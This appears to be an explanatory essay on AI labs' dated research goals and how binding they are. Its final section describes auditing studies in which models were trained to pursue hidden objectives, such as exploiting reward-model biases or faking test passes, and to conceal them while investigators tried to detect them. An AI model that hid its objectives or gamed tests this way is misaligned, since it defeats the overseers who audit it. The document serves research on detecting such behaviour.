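# Dated research goals announced by AI lab leaders, and whether they work as commitments

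## What dated research goals are and which ones AI labs have announced

A dated research goal is a laboratory's public statement that it aims to reach a specific research result by a specific date. The companies that build the most capable AI systems (the "labs") have made a number of these statements since 2023. In July 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set a goal of working out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In October 2025, it announced that it wanted an AI system able to work as a research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, aims by 2027 to detect most problems in a model by examining its internal workings. Since February 2026, it has also kept a public list of safety goals, each with a due date. As of 4 December 2026, some of these dates have passed, and several more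 fall within the next six weeks.

### Goals, predictions and commitments

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contains both a dated research goal and a prediction. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, dates the essay to 24 April 2025. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is a dated research goal because it names a result, a year and the organisation trying to achieve it. A few paragraphs earlier, he wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. This is a prediction because it states what he expects to happen. It could be wrong, but nobody could break it as they could a commitment, and it would still come true if another lab did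 the work.

The bet's date is somewhere between 2030 and 2035, while the goal's is 2027. Detecting "most model problems" may be easier than the full diagnostic scan he was betting on. Or the company may have been aiming for a result sooner than its head expected it, since a lab can sincerely pursue a goal that it thinks it will probably miss.

A commitment is a statement that gives others a claon the speaker, so that falling short without good reason wrongs them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a clear example: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." (A Risk Report is Anthropic's public account of the dangers its models pose and why it is going ahead despite them.) The sentence doesn't use "aim" or "hope", publishing is within the company's power, and a reader who finds no report after six months has grounds for complaint. In the same document,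 Anthropic calls its dated safety goals "not hard commitments", though a lab's label for a statement doesn't settle how binding the statement is.

Press coverage can present a goal as a prediction. A columnist at The Information described OpenAI's dates for its AI research intern and AI researcher as a "very specific prediction" of what the company "expects" to have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned that the company "may totally fail" to meet those dates.

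### What a goal is for, and what a lab can promise

A capability goal is a goal to make AI systems able to do more, and a safety goal is a goal to make them better understood, controlled or protected. OpenAI's automated researcher is a capability goal and Anthropic's interpretability target is a safety goal, but the labs' own statements suggest that the two categories overlap. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the four-year target, proposed to reach a safety result by building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which is itself a considerable capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research, and Amodei wants Anthropic to sell interpretability to industries that need explanations for decisions. The workable rule is to classify a goal by the result it names, whatever the lab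 hopes to do with that result. By that rule, the Superalignment target is a safety goal and the automated researcher is still a capability goal.

Labs can announce outcome goals, which are results that effort alone cannot guarantee, or input pledges, which are promises of resources that the lab can deliver if it chooses. OpenAI's Superalignment announcement included both. It set a goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years, and it pledged 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by the time of the announcement, spread over the same four years. Fortune (2024) later reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received that computing power.

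Many goals fall somewhere between a scientific breakthrough and a budget item. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of former entries on its public list, includes a target to write an internal report on how long the company should keep customer data. Anthropic was "highly confident" of finishing the report, which was reasonable because staff can finish a report just by working on it. Another entry called for an in-house method of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. The company expressed only "moderate confidence" in meeting that goal because "this is a research problem and progress may be hard to predict".

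### Interpretability, alignment and recursive self-improvement

**Interpretability** is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and Amodei describes the result as vast matrices of billions of numbers, which nobody can simply read. Researchers look inside the model for features, which are patterns that correspond to concepts, and for circuits, which are chains of features that carry out a step of reasoning. For example, if a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. A check on a model's internals would be useful for safety because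 a model that had learned to deceive could not be trusted to answer questions about its own honesty.

**Alignment** means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In 2023, OpenAI posed the hard version of this problem, asking how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans "follow human intent". A standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people judge a model's answers and trains the model to produce answers like the ones they prefer. It works as long as the judges can tell good work from bad. OpenAI worried that people will not be able to supervise systems far more intelligent than themselves, which it calls superintelligence, and that the technique will then fail.

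**Recursive self-improvement** is the process in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, which can then do the same. OpenAI's 2026 post abbreviates it to RSI without ever spelling it out, as Willison (2026) pointed out on his weblog. Anthropic's scaling policy defines one version of it numerically. The company will treat AI research as dramatically accelerated when one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought at the earlier pace, and automation is plausibly the main cause. For example, if computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input need not yield twice the progress.

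OpenAI's intern and researcher are steps toward full recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI admits in its 2026 post that it does not yet know how to get there safely. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the dangers of this acceleration and called for a voluntary slowdown in an essay published at the same time.

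### The main cases

After announcing a goal, a lab may move it, retire it or let it lapse. A moved goal has a new date. A retired goal is one the lab has openly withdrawn. A lapsed goal is one the lab no longer pursues or mentions but has not withdrawn. Self-grading means that the lab that set a goal also decides whether it met the goal.

The table begins with the Superalignment target. OpenAI has since disbanded the team it set up to pursue it, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*. The intern and researcher goals come from a presentation that Altman and Pachocki gave in October 2025. Pachocki presented both dates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Altman then repeated them on X, in a post quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026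 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

Anthropic's list has a more formal origin in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, from September 2023, was the first framework of its type from any company, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar ones. The third version, announced on 24 February 2026, requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals covering security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy (Anthropic, 2026). Judging by the archive and change log, the list started with eight goals.

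| Who spoke, and where | Operative words | Hedge | Due | State on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announcement of the Superalignment team, 5 July 2023 | "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" | "we're not guaranteed to succeed" | July 2027 | Date still ahead; team disbanded |
| Amodei, essay on his own website, April 2025 | "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" | None in the sentence itself; he adds that the odds improve if the whole field joins in | "by 2027", no month given | Not yet due |
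| Pachocki in a presentation and Altman on X, October 2025 | "automated AI research intern" | "We may totally fail at this goal" | September 2026 | OpenAI declared it reached on 6 September 2026, by its own measurements |
| The same presentation and post | "true automated AI researcher" | The same | March 2028 | Not yet due; OpenAI reports "strong progress" |
| Anthropic, Frontier Safety Roadmap, February 2026 | "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" | Not "hard commitments"; "subject to change" | First list: 1 April 2026 to 1 July 2027 | Of the first eight, Anthropic reports four complete, has retired one and keeps three; it has added two, the earlier due 15 December 2026 |

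### Why the labs announce dates

Recruitment is the clearest motive in the two older texts. OpenAI introduced its four-year target and said in the next sentence that it was looking for excellent machine-learning researchers and engineers. It ended the post by urging people who had succeeded in machine learning but had never worked on alignment to "make the switch".

Amodei states his 2027 goal in a passage urging researchers in companies, universities and nonprofits to work on interpretability. He also urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it, invites neuroscientists to join the field, and mentions that his own team is hiring. He adds that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and that competitors who don't want this to happen should invest in it too. He explains the urgency by saying that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses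 in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that interpretability has to mature in time to matter. The goal's date matches this forecast, though he does not say outright that the forecast is the reason for it.

OpenAI gave a different reason for announcing its intern and researcher goals. Altman wrote that, given the extraordinary potential impacts, the company thought it "in the public interest to be transparent" about goals it had set internally. Nearly a year later, OpenAI added that people need to know where the most advanced AI is heading if they are to have a meaningful say in how it develops. The company also wanted to encourage a norm of disclosure, and argued that the law should require AI developers, including OpenAI, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic makes a similar but more practical case for its Roadmap. It says that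 policymakers and customers should know where safety practices are going, and that other developers might publish their own goals, which Anthropic could learn from.

Anthropic's remaining reason concerns its own staff. It wants the Roadmap to act as a "forcing function", a public target that makes an organisation coordinate and prioritise the work. According to the RSP, this kind of safety work requires collaboration, and sometimes sacrifices, from several parts of the business, and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Anthropic cites earlier versions of the policy as a precedent. They required stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, once the company's models reached certain capabilities. Anthropic says this requirement spurred it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons content. It switched the safeguards on in May 2025.

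The same reasoning can also lead a lab not to set a date. In May 2026, after finishing the internal report on data retention, Anthropic decided not to add a follow-up goal to the Roadmap. It explained that it was starting a major project on the subject anyway and that "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions".

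## Deciding how far an announced goal binds the lab

Anthropic wants its Roadmap goals to push its staff to act, but it also wants to remain free to change those goals. Not everyone accepts that a lab can have both. The disagreement affects every dated research goal, because it determines what outsiders can fairly complain about when a lab misses the date. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version of Anthropic's RSP, thinks a public goal works better because it is weaker than a commitment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a lab has to answer for whatever it led people to rely on, whatever the lab called it. Sam Altman presented OpenAI's goals as information the public ought to have, and offered no assurance that the company would meet them.

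### How Anthropic replaced a commitment with goals

Karnofsky and Mowshowitz are arguing about the same event. Anthropic built its original policy from conditional commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping to make biological weapons, the company had to have matching safeguards in place, or pause if it couldn't do so in time. GovAI quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. An escape clause at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version widened the clause, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent ones.

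The third version, in February 2026, dropped the pause. Anthropic turned the safeguards it felt unable to promise alone into recommendations for the whole industry, and used the Roadmap to drive its own work. Its main reason was a collective action problem: if it stopped while less careful developers continued, the world might end up less safe. It also doubted that one company could meet the higher requirements, citing a report by the research institute RAND that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to pass them, but said this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. It chose "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets instead.

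### Karnofsky's case for a weaker statement

Karnofsky helped design this kind of policy in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He says the idea was that a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a safety standard it had publicly set itself, and that this never depended on unbreakable commitments.

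Karnofsky's best evidence is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. Researchers had to invent filters for dangerous requests. Other teams then had to build the filters into live products, keep running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemptions, and get the partners who also host Claude to apply the same rules. These teams had different managers and other priorities. Everyone knew that the company had declared the goal and that its leaders backed it, so anyone who held up the work could expect an argument. Karnofsky thinks most of the policy's force came from this shared knowledge. He is not a neutral source, and he says he is unsure whether the filters deserved all the effort they got.

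Karnofsky thinks the same policy did harm where it demanded more than the company could do. The next safety levels seemed to require protecting Claude from hackers backed by governments. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in that time without halting development, perhaps for years. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't take effect. Anyone assessing a new model knew that finding it above the capability threshold would force Anthropic to stop while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't believe anyone made an unreasonable call, but he felt pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold. GovAI describes the same perverse incentive.

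Karnofsky recommends setting targets that are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by chasing his personal best than by chasing the world record. The target also has to be worth hitting, which is hard to judge years ahead. For example, Anthropic's security commitment led it to work hard on limiting how fast data can leave its systems, so that a thief would struggle to copy a whole model. Karnofsky considers this a good bet on balance, but worries that it displaced duller security work that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

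When Anthropic misses a goal, the company will be embarrassed, its leaders will be annoyed, and performance reviews will suffer. Karnofsky concedes that this is a weaker incentive than having to stop training models, and he leaves open whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments.

### Mowshowitz's case that reliance binds

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, accepts much of the practical argument. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to act on the old policy, and says that almost nobody wants the company to pause merely because it once said it would. But he objects that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and that a good reason for breaking a promise doesn't undo the harm of breaking it. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka thinks the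 old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for making promises it couldn't keep.

The case depends on what Anthropic led people to believe. Habryka says he asked employees about an earlier, vaguer understanding that Anthropic wouldn't push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. By his account, they told him on more than a dozen occasions that the scaling policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, and that it was an explicit commitment he could hold the company to. When a critic complained in writing that the policy left it unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Hubinger has since explained that he was describing the policy's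 conditions and never claimed that they wouldn't change.

Hubinger's defence is sound if read literally, but someone who asks when a company will pause usually also wants to know whether it will. The most telling evidence comes from Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee. He thinks critics have taken the Hubinger exchange out of context, but he grants their larger point that the company and many of its staff presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" in 2023 and 2024 than the new policy reflects. He calls this poor judgement, including his own. His account is stronger evidence than the conversations Habryka reports, for which we have only Habryka's word, because Thomas had every reason to deny the charge.

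Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who works on AI risk, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment but doubted its effect on regulation.

Mowshowitz also sees a pattern of requirements changing "when inconvenient". Anthropic's changelog contains a possible example. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards the same month. Anthropic said the dangers the standard addressed didn't call for such protection. That may well be right, but the timing gave outsiders a reason to wonder whether the company had changed the requirement for convenience.

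### Altman's case for disclosure

Altman begins his post, reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), by saying that OpenAI has "set internal goals". The company already had these goals and could have pursued them in private. On this view, announcing a goal is like giving notice of a plan to build a chemical plant. The neighbours have a strong interest in knowing about the plan and its date, but very little interest in holding the builder to the schedule. The caveat "We may totally fail at this goal" then helps readers judge how much weight to put on the date.

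In practice, if publishing a target obliged a lab to meet it, a prudent lab would keep its targets secret or announce only those it was sure to meet. The public would then lose early notice of the projects that could affect it most. OpenAI took the same position in September 2026, when it called transparency about particular risks, incidents and safeguards "necessary, but not sufficient".

Disclosing a goal with hedges still benefits the company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East put the intern goal in the same headline as a $1.4 trillion plan for computing power. Investors and job applicants can read the dates as a sign of confidence, and OpenAI gets credit if it succeeds but can point to its hedges if it fails.

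### How the three positions answer one another

Karnofsky answers the charge of broken promises by saying that the policy always allowed for revision, and that nobody should have expected a first attempt at a new kind of risk management to change only in its details. He says he would never have agreed to limit revisions that way. He has also asked who promised what, and who made important decisions because of it. He worries that if people treat every loosening as a disgrace, companies will become afraid to admit mistakes. Habryka grants that Karnofsky, unlike other Anthropic staff, had always described the policy as a lower level of commitment.

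No court enforces a voluntary commitment, so Mowshowitz argues that companies are deterred from breaking one by the prospect of people's fury. Karnofsky treats that fury as a further reason to stop making commitments, which in Mowshowitz's view gives up what made them work. Mowshowitz expects published aspirations to do some good, since they make a company more likely to act, but he thinks they do very little to hold it to them once it has decided not to act.

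Mowshowitz asks Anthropic's staff to stop saying "committed" unless they mean it, and endorses the suggestion that they say "intending". Altman's post already meets that standard. His approach would appeal less to someone who wanted Karnofsky's forcing function, because disclosing a goal doesn't oblige anyone to grade the result. But OpenAI hardly needs public embarrassment to make it build more capable systems, since it has strong commercial reasons to do so. Safety work can conflict with commercial priorities, so wording that suits a capability goal may be too weak for a safety goal.

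### What Anthropic's policy still requires

By GovAI's reading, Anthropic's new policy still contains some commitments, although Mowshowitz wrote that "from this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent." Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic still undertakes to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, publish Risk Reports, and maintain the Roadmap. It must also have an officer in charge of the policy and a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside party checks whether it followed its main procedures.

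Other commitments are conditional. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match it. If Anthropic alone has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research, it says it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. Mowshowitz's second essay, *Dive Into The Details*, points out that these conditions omit the most likely situation, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards. GovAI also finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even its unconditional commitments.

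Apart from ASL-3, the firmest of these promises concern documents and procedures. They oblige Anthropic to tell people what it is doing far more than to do any particular thing. In the second essay, Mowshowitz says the "soft" commitments that matter most are the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the sign-offs by senior people.

Anthropic can weaken the commitments in its policy, as it did in July 2026. When GovAI wrote its analysis, the policy required Anthropic to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who hold regular security clearance. The company now has to share them with at least 200 employees and give everyone else with that clearance a version with minimal redactions. It cited the sensitivity of the information and its own growth, and recorded the change in the changelog. The board has to approve such revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee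 the company, and Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Outsiders can therefore hold Anthropic to the current text, but only until the company openly replaces it.

GovAI's authors disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still wanted more unconditional promises, and suggested that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. Outsiders could then hold the company to that effort even where nobody can guarantee the result.

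### When a stated intention creates a duty

People can give their word without calling it a commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) points out that promises are odd because we owe them only to the people we made them to, and we create the duty just by speaking. David Hume compared creating a duty this way to transubstantiation.

In one family of theories, promising is a power to give someone else authority over what you do. In David Owens's example, if you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz compares promises with decisions. Both rule out some options to open up others, but a promise is a commitment to another person. On this account, a dated research goal looks like a published decision. Anthropic can rewrite its Roadmap without asking anyone outside the company, so it has not given outsiders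 the authority that a promise would.

Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, contrasts two other explanations of why we must keep promises. Some philosophers hold that we have a duty to uphold a useful social practice. Others, including Scanlon, hold that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. Under Scanlon's central principle, a speaker is bound if he deliberately leads the listener to expect that he will do something, knows that she wants to be assured of it, and is trying to give her that assurance, with good reason to think he has succeeded. Both of them must also know all this. He then has to do what he said, unless she releases him or he has some special justification.

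Breaking an assurance can wrong someone who never acted on it. *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, retells one of Scanlon's examples. A man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have done nothing differently if you hadn't promised, but you would still wrong him by telling it. This bears on Karnofsky's request for specifics. People who took jobs because of Anthropic's policy may have the largest grievance, but others who received a sincere assurance also have a complaint.

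Scanlon also has weaker principles for cases where a speaker raises an expectation without giving assurance. Under these, the speaker meets his duty if he warns the other person in time that she is mistaken about his intentions. Some philosophers think that even a promise creates no more than this duty to prevent harm from reliance. By their standard, Anthropic mostly met its obligation by announcing the change before any pause was due. By Scanlon's, a warning isn't enough. Anthropic would need either the consent of the people it assured, which it didn't have, or a special justification, for which the collective action problem is the obvious candidate. GovAI largely accepts that justification. Mowshowitz accepts that the old policy had to go, but his complaint extends to the social practice of promising, because a broken promise gives other labs and governments less reason to trust the next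 one, even though they never received any assurance.

A lab that announces a goal without assuring anyone of the result still takes on some duties. It has to mean what it says and try to reach the goal. If it assigns nobody to the work, it no longer has that goal, and its public statement has become false. If it changes its mind, it should warn the people who are likely to be planning around the date. It should also explain the outcome, especially if it said it announced the goal because people need to know its plans, since it would then be hard to argue that they don't need to know when those plans fail.

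### A test for announced goals

Five questions bring these points to bear on a particular statement.

1. Who spoke, and for whom? A chief executive who writes "we", or names the company, speaks for the company, and its duty survives his departure. A researcher chatting at an event speaks mainly for himself, unless the company knows what its staff are telling people and lets it stand.
2. Did the speaker give assurance? "We will" and "we commit" invite the listener to stop worrying about whether it will happen. "We aim" reports an intention.
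3. Did the lab invite people to rely on the statement? It did if it used the statement to recruit, to raise money or to answer critics.
4. Could the lab bring about the result simply by deciding to? It can always publish a document or stop training a model. It can't decide to make a discovery.
5. What hedge did the speaker attach, and what does it cover? "We may fail" excuses failure. It doesn't excuse giving up quietly.

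If a lab assured people it would do something within its power, it must do it or have a very good justification for not doing it. If it only encouraged people to rely on the goal, it owes them a timely warning if it won't meet it. Where the result depends on unsolved research, people can reasonably expect the lab to try and to be candid, unless it knowingly guaranteed the outcome, in which case they can expect more.

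Anthropic's old pause pledge was close to a promise by this test. The company made it in an official policy, in the language of commitment, and according to Thomas its staff made it sound even firmer. The company always had the power to pause. The main hedges were its right to revise the policy and an escape clause in a footnote. Mowshowitz is right about that pledge. Karnofsky's argument for weaker goals is a reason not to make another like it, but it doesn't show that nobody was entitled to hold Anthropic to the first.

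### What Anthropic and OpenAI owe on three current goals

The Roadmap goal in the table is for Anthropic, by 1 January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic calls this an "eyes on everything" state.

| | Amodei: detect most model problems by 2027 | Altman: research intern by September 2026, AI researcher by March 2028 | Roadmap: "eyes on everything" by 1 January 2027 |
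|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Chief executive on his own website, naming a goal of Anthropic's | Chief executive on X, writing as "we" | The company, in a document its own policy requires |
| Assurance | None | Expressly withheld | Of open grading, but not of the result |
| Reliance | Mild: he hopes to draw researchers into the field | On the information, not on success | Staff should organise around it; policymakers and customers should take note |
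| Control | Over effort | Over effort, and over whether to go ahead at all | Over most of it |
| Hedge | None in the sentence | "We may totally fail" | "Subject to change", within limits |

Amodei's goal binds Anthropic to a serious attempt. It isn't a guarantee, even without a hedge, because he called it a goal and research can fail. Nor is the 2027 date a condition on releasing very powerful models. Gülen quotes Amodei as "very concerned about deploying such systems without a better handle on interpretability", but that isn't a promise to hold them back until Anthropic has a tool of this kind. Anthropic owes the public a plain statement of whether it reached the goal, with reasons if it didn't, and an earlier warning if it drops the work. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the effort because the goal doesn't specify staff or a budget. GovAI's suggestion of a minimum investment would help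 here too.

OpenAI wrongs nobody by reaching its goals late. If it slowed down because the work had become dangerous, it would have to explain the delay but not apologize for it. OpenAI owes updates to the people an automated researcher would affect, who need to hear if it is coming sooner than March 2028 as much as if it is coming later. It should also tell them if it changes what it means by "automated researcher".

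For the intern, OpenAI has met the most basic duty by declaring a result and defining what it measured. It also owes an account of the whole goal as Altman first stated it, including running on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips that AI systems run on. In the September 2026 post, OpenAI added that it aims to build the researcher "safely" and have it work "under human supervision". The company has much more control over those conditions than over the date. The warning that "we may totally fail" applied to missing the goals, and it would not excuse reaching them without human supervision.

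Anthropic's Roadmap goal is the most binding. Building records and monitoring them depends largely on engineering and priorities, and Anthropic writes that it hopes and expects to meet its targets "on time or ahead of schedule". The company allows itself to change a goal when it learns more about how to reduce risk, but says it will strive not to weaken one "because we simply can't execute". If it lowered this goal in December merely because the work was behind, it would go against its own stated standard.

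The wording leaves it unclear how firm the goal is, though. The Roadmap's title for it is "Moving toward" an eyes-on-everything state, which almost any progress would satisfy. In the RSP, Anthropic lists the same project among the things it "will" do in connection with models that can automate AI research, and uses the verb "achieve". A footnote describes that list as a summary of "commitments" found elsewhere, although Anthropic insists that Roadmap goals aren't hard commitments. GovAI reads the passage as a commitment to pursue the goals once models cross that threshold, which Anthropic thinks could plausibly happen as soon as early 2027. From then on, merely claiming some progress would no longer be enough.

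Anthropic has to report a missed target, even though hitting the target is optional. Its policy requires each Risk Report to cover changes to the Roadmap and "any cases where we failed to meet our goals". If the monitoring isn't in place on 1 January, the company must say so in its next Risk Report.

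## Turning a goal into a test: Anthropic's interpretability goal for 2027

Anthropic owes the public a plain statement of whether it reached its interpretability goal, but someone first has to define what counts as reaching it, because Amodei didn't. He wrote that Anthropic wants to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Nearly every word of that has an easy reading and a hard one, and Anthropic could hardly miss the goal if it chose between them after seeing its results.

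### What the sentence could mean

"Model problems" is the loosest term. Amodei comes closest to defining it a few paragraphs earlier, where he describes a "brain scan" that would look for tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. He calls the scan a long-run aspiration, so the 2027 goal presumably covers less. How much less matters, because a tool that caught only made-up citations and similar nuisances would do little about the dangers that led Amodei to write the essay.

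Testing whether a tool detects "most" problems requires a total, which could be a count of kinds of problem, flawed models, or individual bad answers. A tool that recognised eight out of fourteen kinds of problem would detect most kinds, but nobody should trust it if the eight included flattery and excessive cheerfulness while the six it missed included sabotage. A deeper difficulty is that nobody has a full list of the problems in a real model, since the list would have to include the ones that everyone has missed. Testers can therefore calculate a percentage only for models whose flaws they already know.

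"Detect" could mean raising an alarm that something is wrong with a model, working out what is wrong, or finding traces of a problem that staff already suspect. The last is much easier. "Reliably" has to cover false alarms as well as missed problems, because a tool that flags every model never misses anything. It should also mean that the tool works on models trained in different ways, and the 2026 results suggest that current tools often don't.

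Interpretability is the subject of Amodei's sentence, so a strict reading requires researchers to find the problem by examining a model's internals, without first catching the model misbehaving. A looser reading lets them use interpretability alongside every other method and count any success, which is too easy because they might have found the problem anyway. A sensible compromise is to run the same investigation with and without the interpretability tools, and to credit interpretability with the difference in results.

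The deadline is ambiguous too. "By 2027" could mean by 1 January 2027, which is four weeks away as of 4 December 2026, or by 31 December 2027. Amodei's reason for hurrying favours the earlier date, since a detector finished in December 2027 could come after the very powerful systems he thought might arrive in 2026 or 2027. But he didn't write "before 2027", and many readers wouldn't have inferred a January deadline. It's fairer to ask Anthropic for a progress report in January and to count the goal as missed only if it hasn't been met by the end of 2027.

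### How the goal fits with the five-to-ten-year bet

Amodei's bet that a true "MRI for AI" will arrive within five to ten years helps to choose between the easy and hard readings of the 2027 goal. The two statements fit together best if the goal is a milestone on the way to the MRI. Anthropic would detect problems before it could diagnose them, and would do both in ordinary models before very advanced ones. Amodei says that progress is not all-or-nothing, because every advance makes it easier to look inside a model and find what is wrong. This favours a fairly lenient reading of the goal. The bet's longer timeline would not excuse missing the goal, however, because it applies to a more ambitious result.

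Outsiders have sometimes cited Amodei's bet without mentioning the 2027 goal. A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, cites him for the claim that AI companies project it could take 5–10 years to reliably understand models' internals. That presents one executive's bet as an industry forecast. The memo never mentions the 2027 goal, so a policymaker who relied on it wouldn't know there was anything to ask Anthropic about in 2027.

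### Planting problems to see who finds them

To measure how often a method works, testers need to know which problems a model has, so they add the problems deliberately. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it.

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues ran the best-known exercise of this kind and published it in March 2025 as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the model they built. Its training led it to believe that reward models (programs that score an AI's answers during training, in place of human judges) have certain exploitable biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model catered to these biases and hid this from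 users. Marks and his colleagues then tested whether teams with different kinds of access could discover this objective. Black-box access lets a team see only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also lets it examine the internals.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. In his essay, Amodei describes what appears to be the same exercise and says that multiple teams succeeded, some of which "productively applied interpretability tools". This doesn't establish whether those teams would have failed without the tools. Testing a single model also can't show that a method finds *most* problems, however many teams examine it. Human teams can't repeat the exercise, because they know the answer after the first time.

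Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, dealt with both difficulties. They replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time, and built 56 flawed models for it to investigate. They based the models on Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model from Meta, and chose 14 behaviours to plant. These included subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, trying to make users emotionally attached, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems to pass the tests.

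The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a model of the same name had behaved that way. Many of the models then disclosed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the game too easy, so the researchers trained them to hide it. For half the models, they used only examples of answers that didn't disclose the behaviour. For the other half, they also penalised disclosures. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

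The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It chatted with a target, used any extra tool the researchers had given it, and then made ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each target and each tool.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Three tools raised that to 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% without examining the target's internals. Each used a helper model to write many different prompts, such as the opening of a text for the target to continue, and gave the investigator all the results. Simpler versions, in which the investigator wrote the prompts itself, did no better than chat.

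The researchers also tried five interpretability tools. Some of these listed the features active inside the target or translated its internal activity into words. Others altered the activity to push the target towards honesty or confession. Their average effect depended on how the target had been trained:

| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Success with an interpretability tool, compared with chat alone |
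|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Examples only | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Demonstrations | Examples only | About the same (roughly 34%) |
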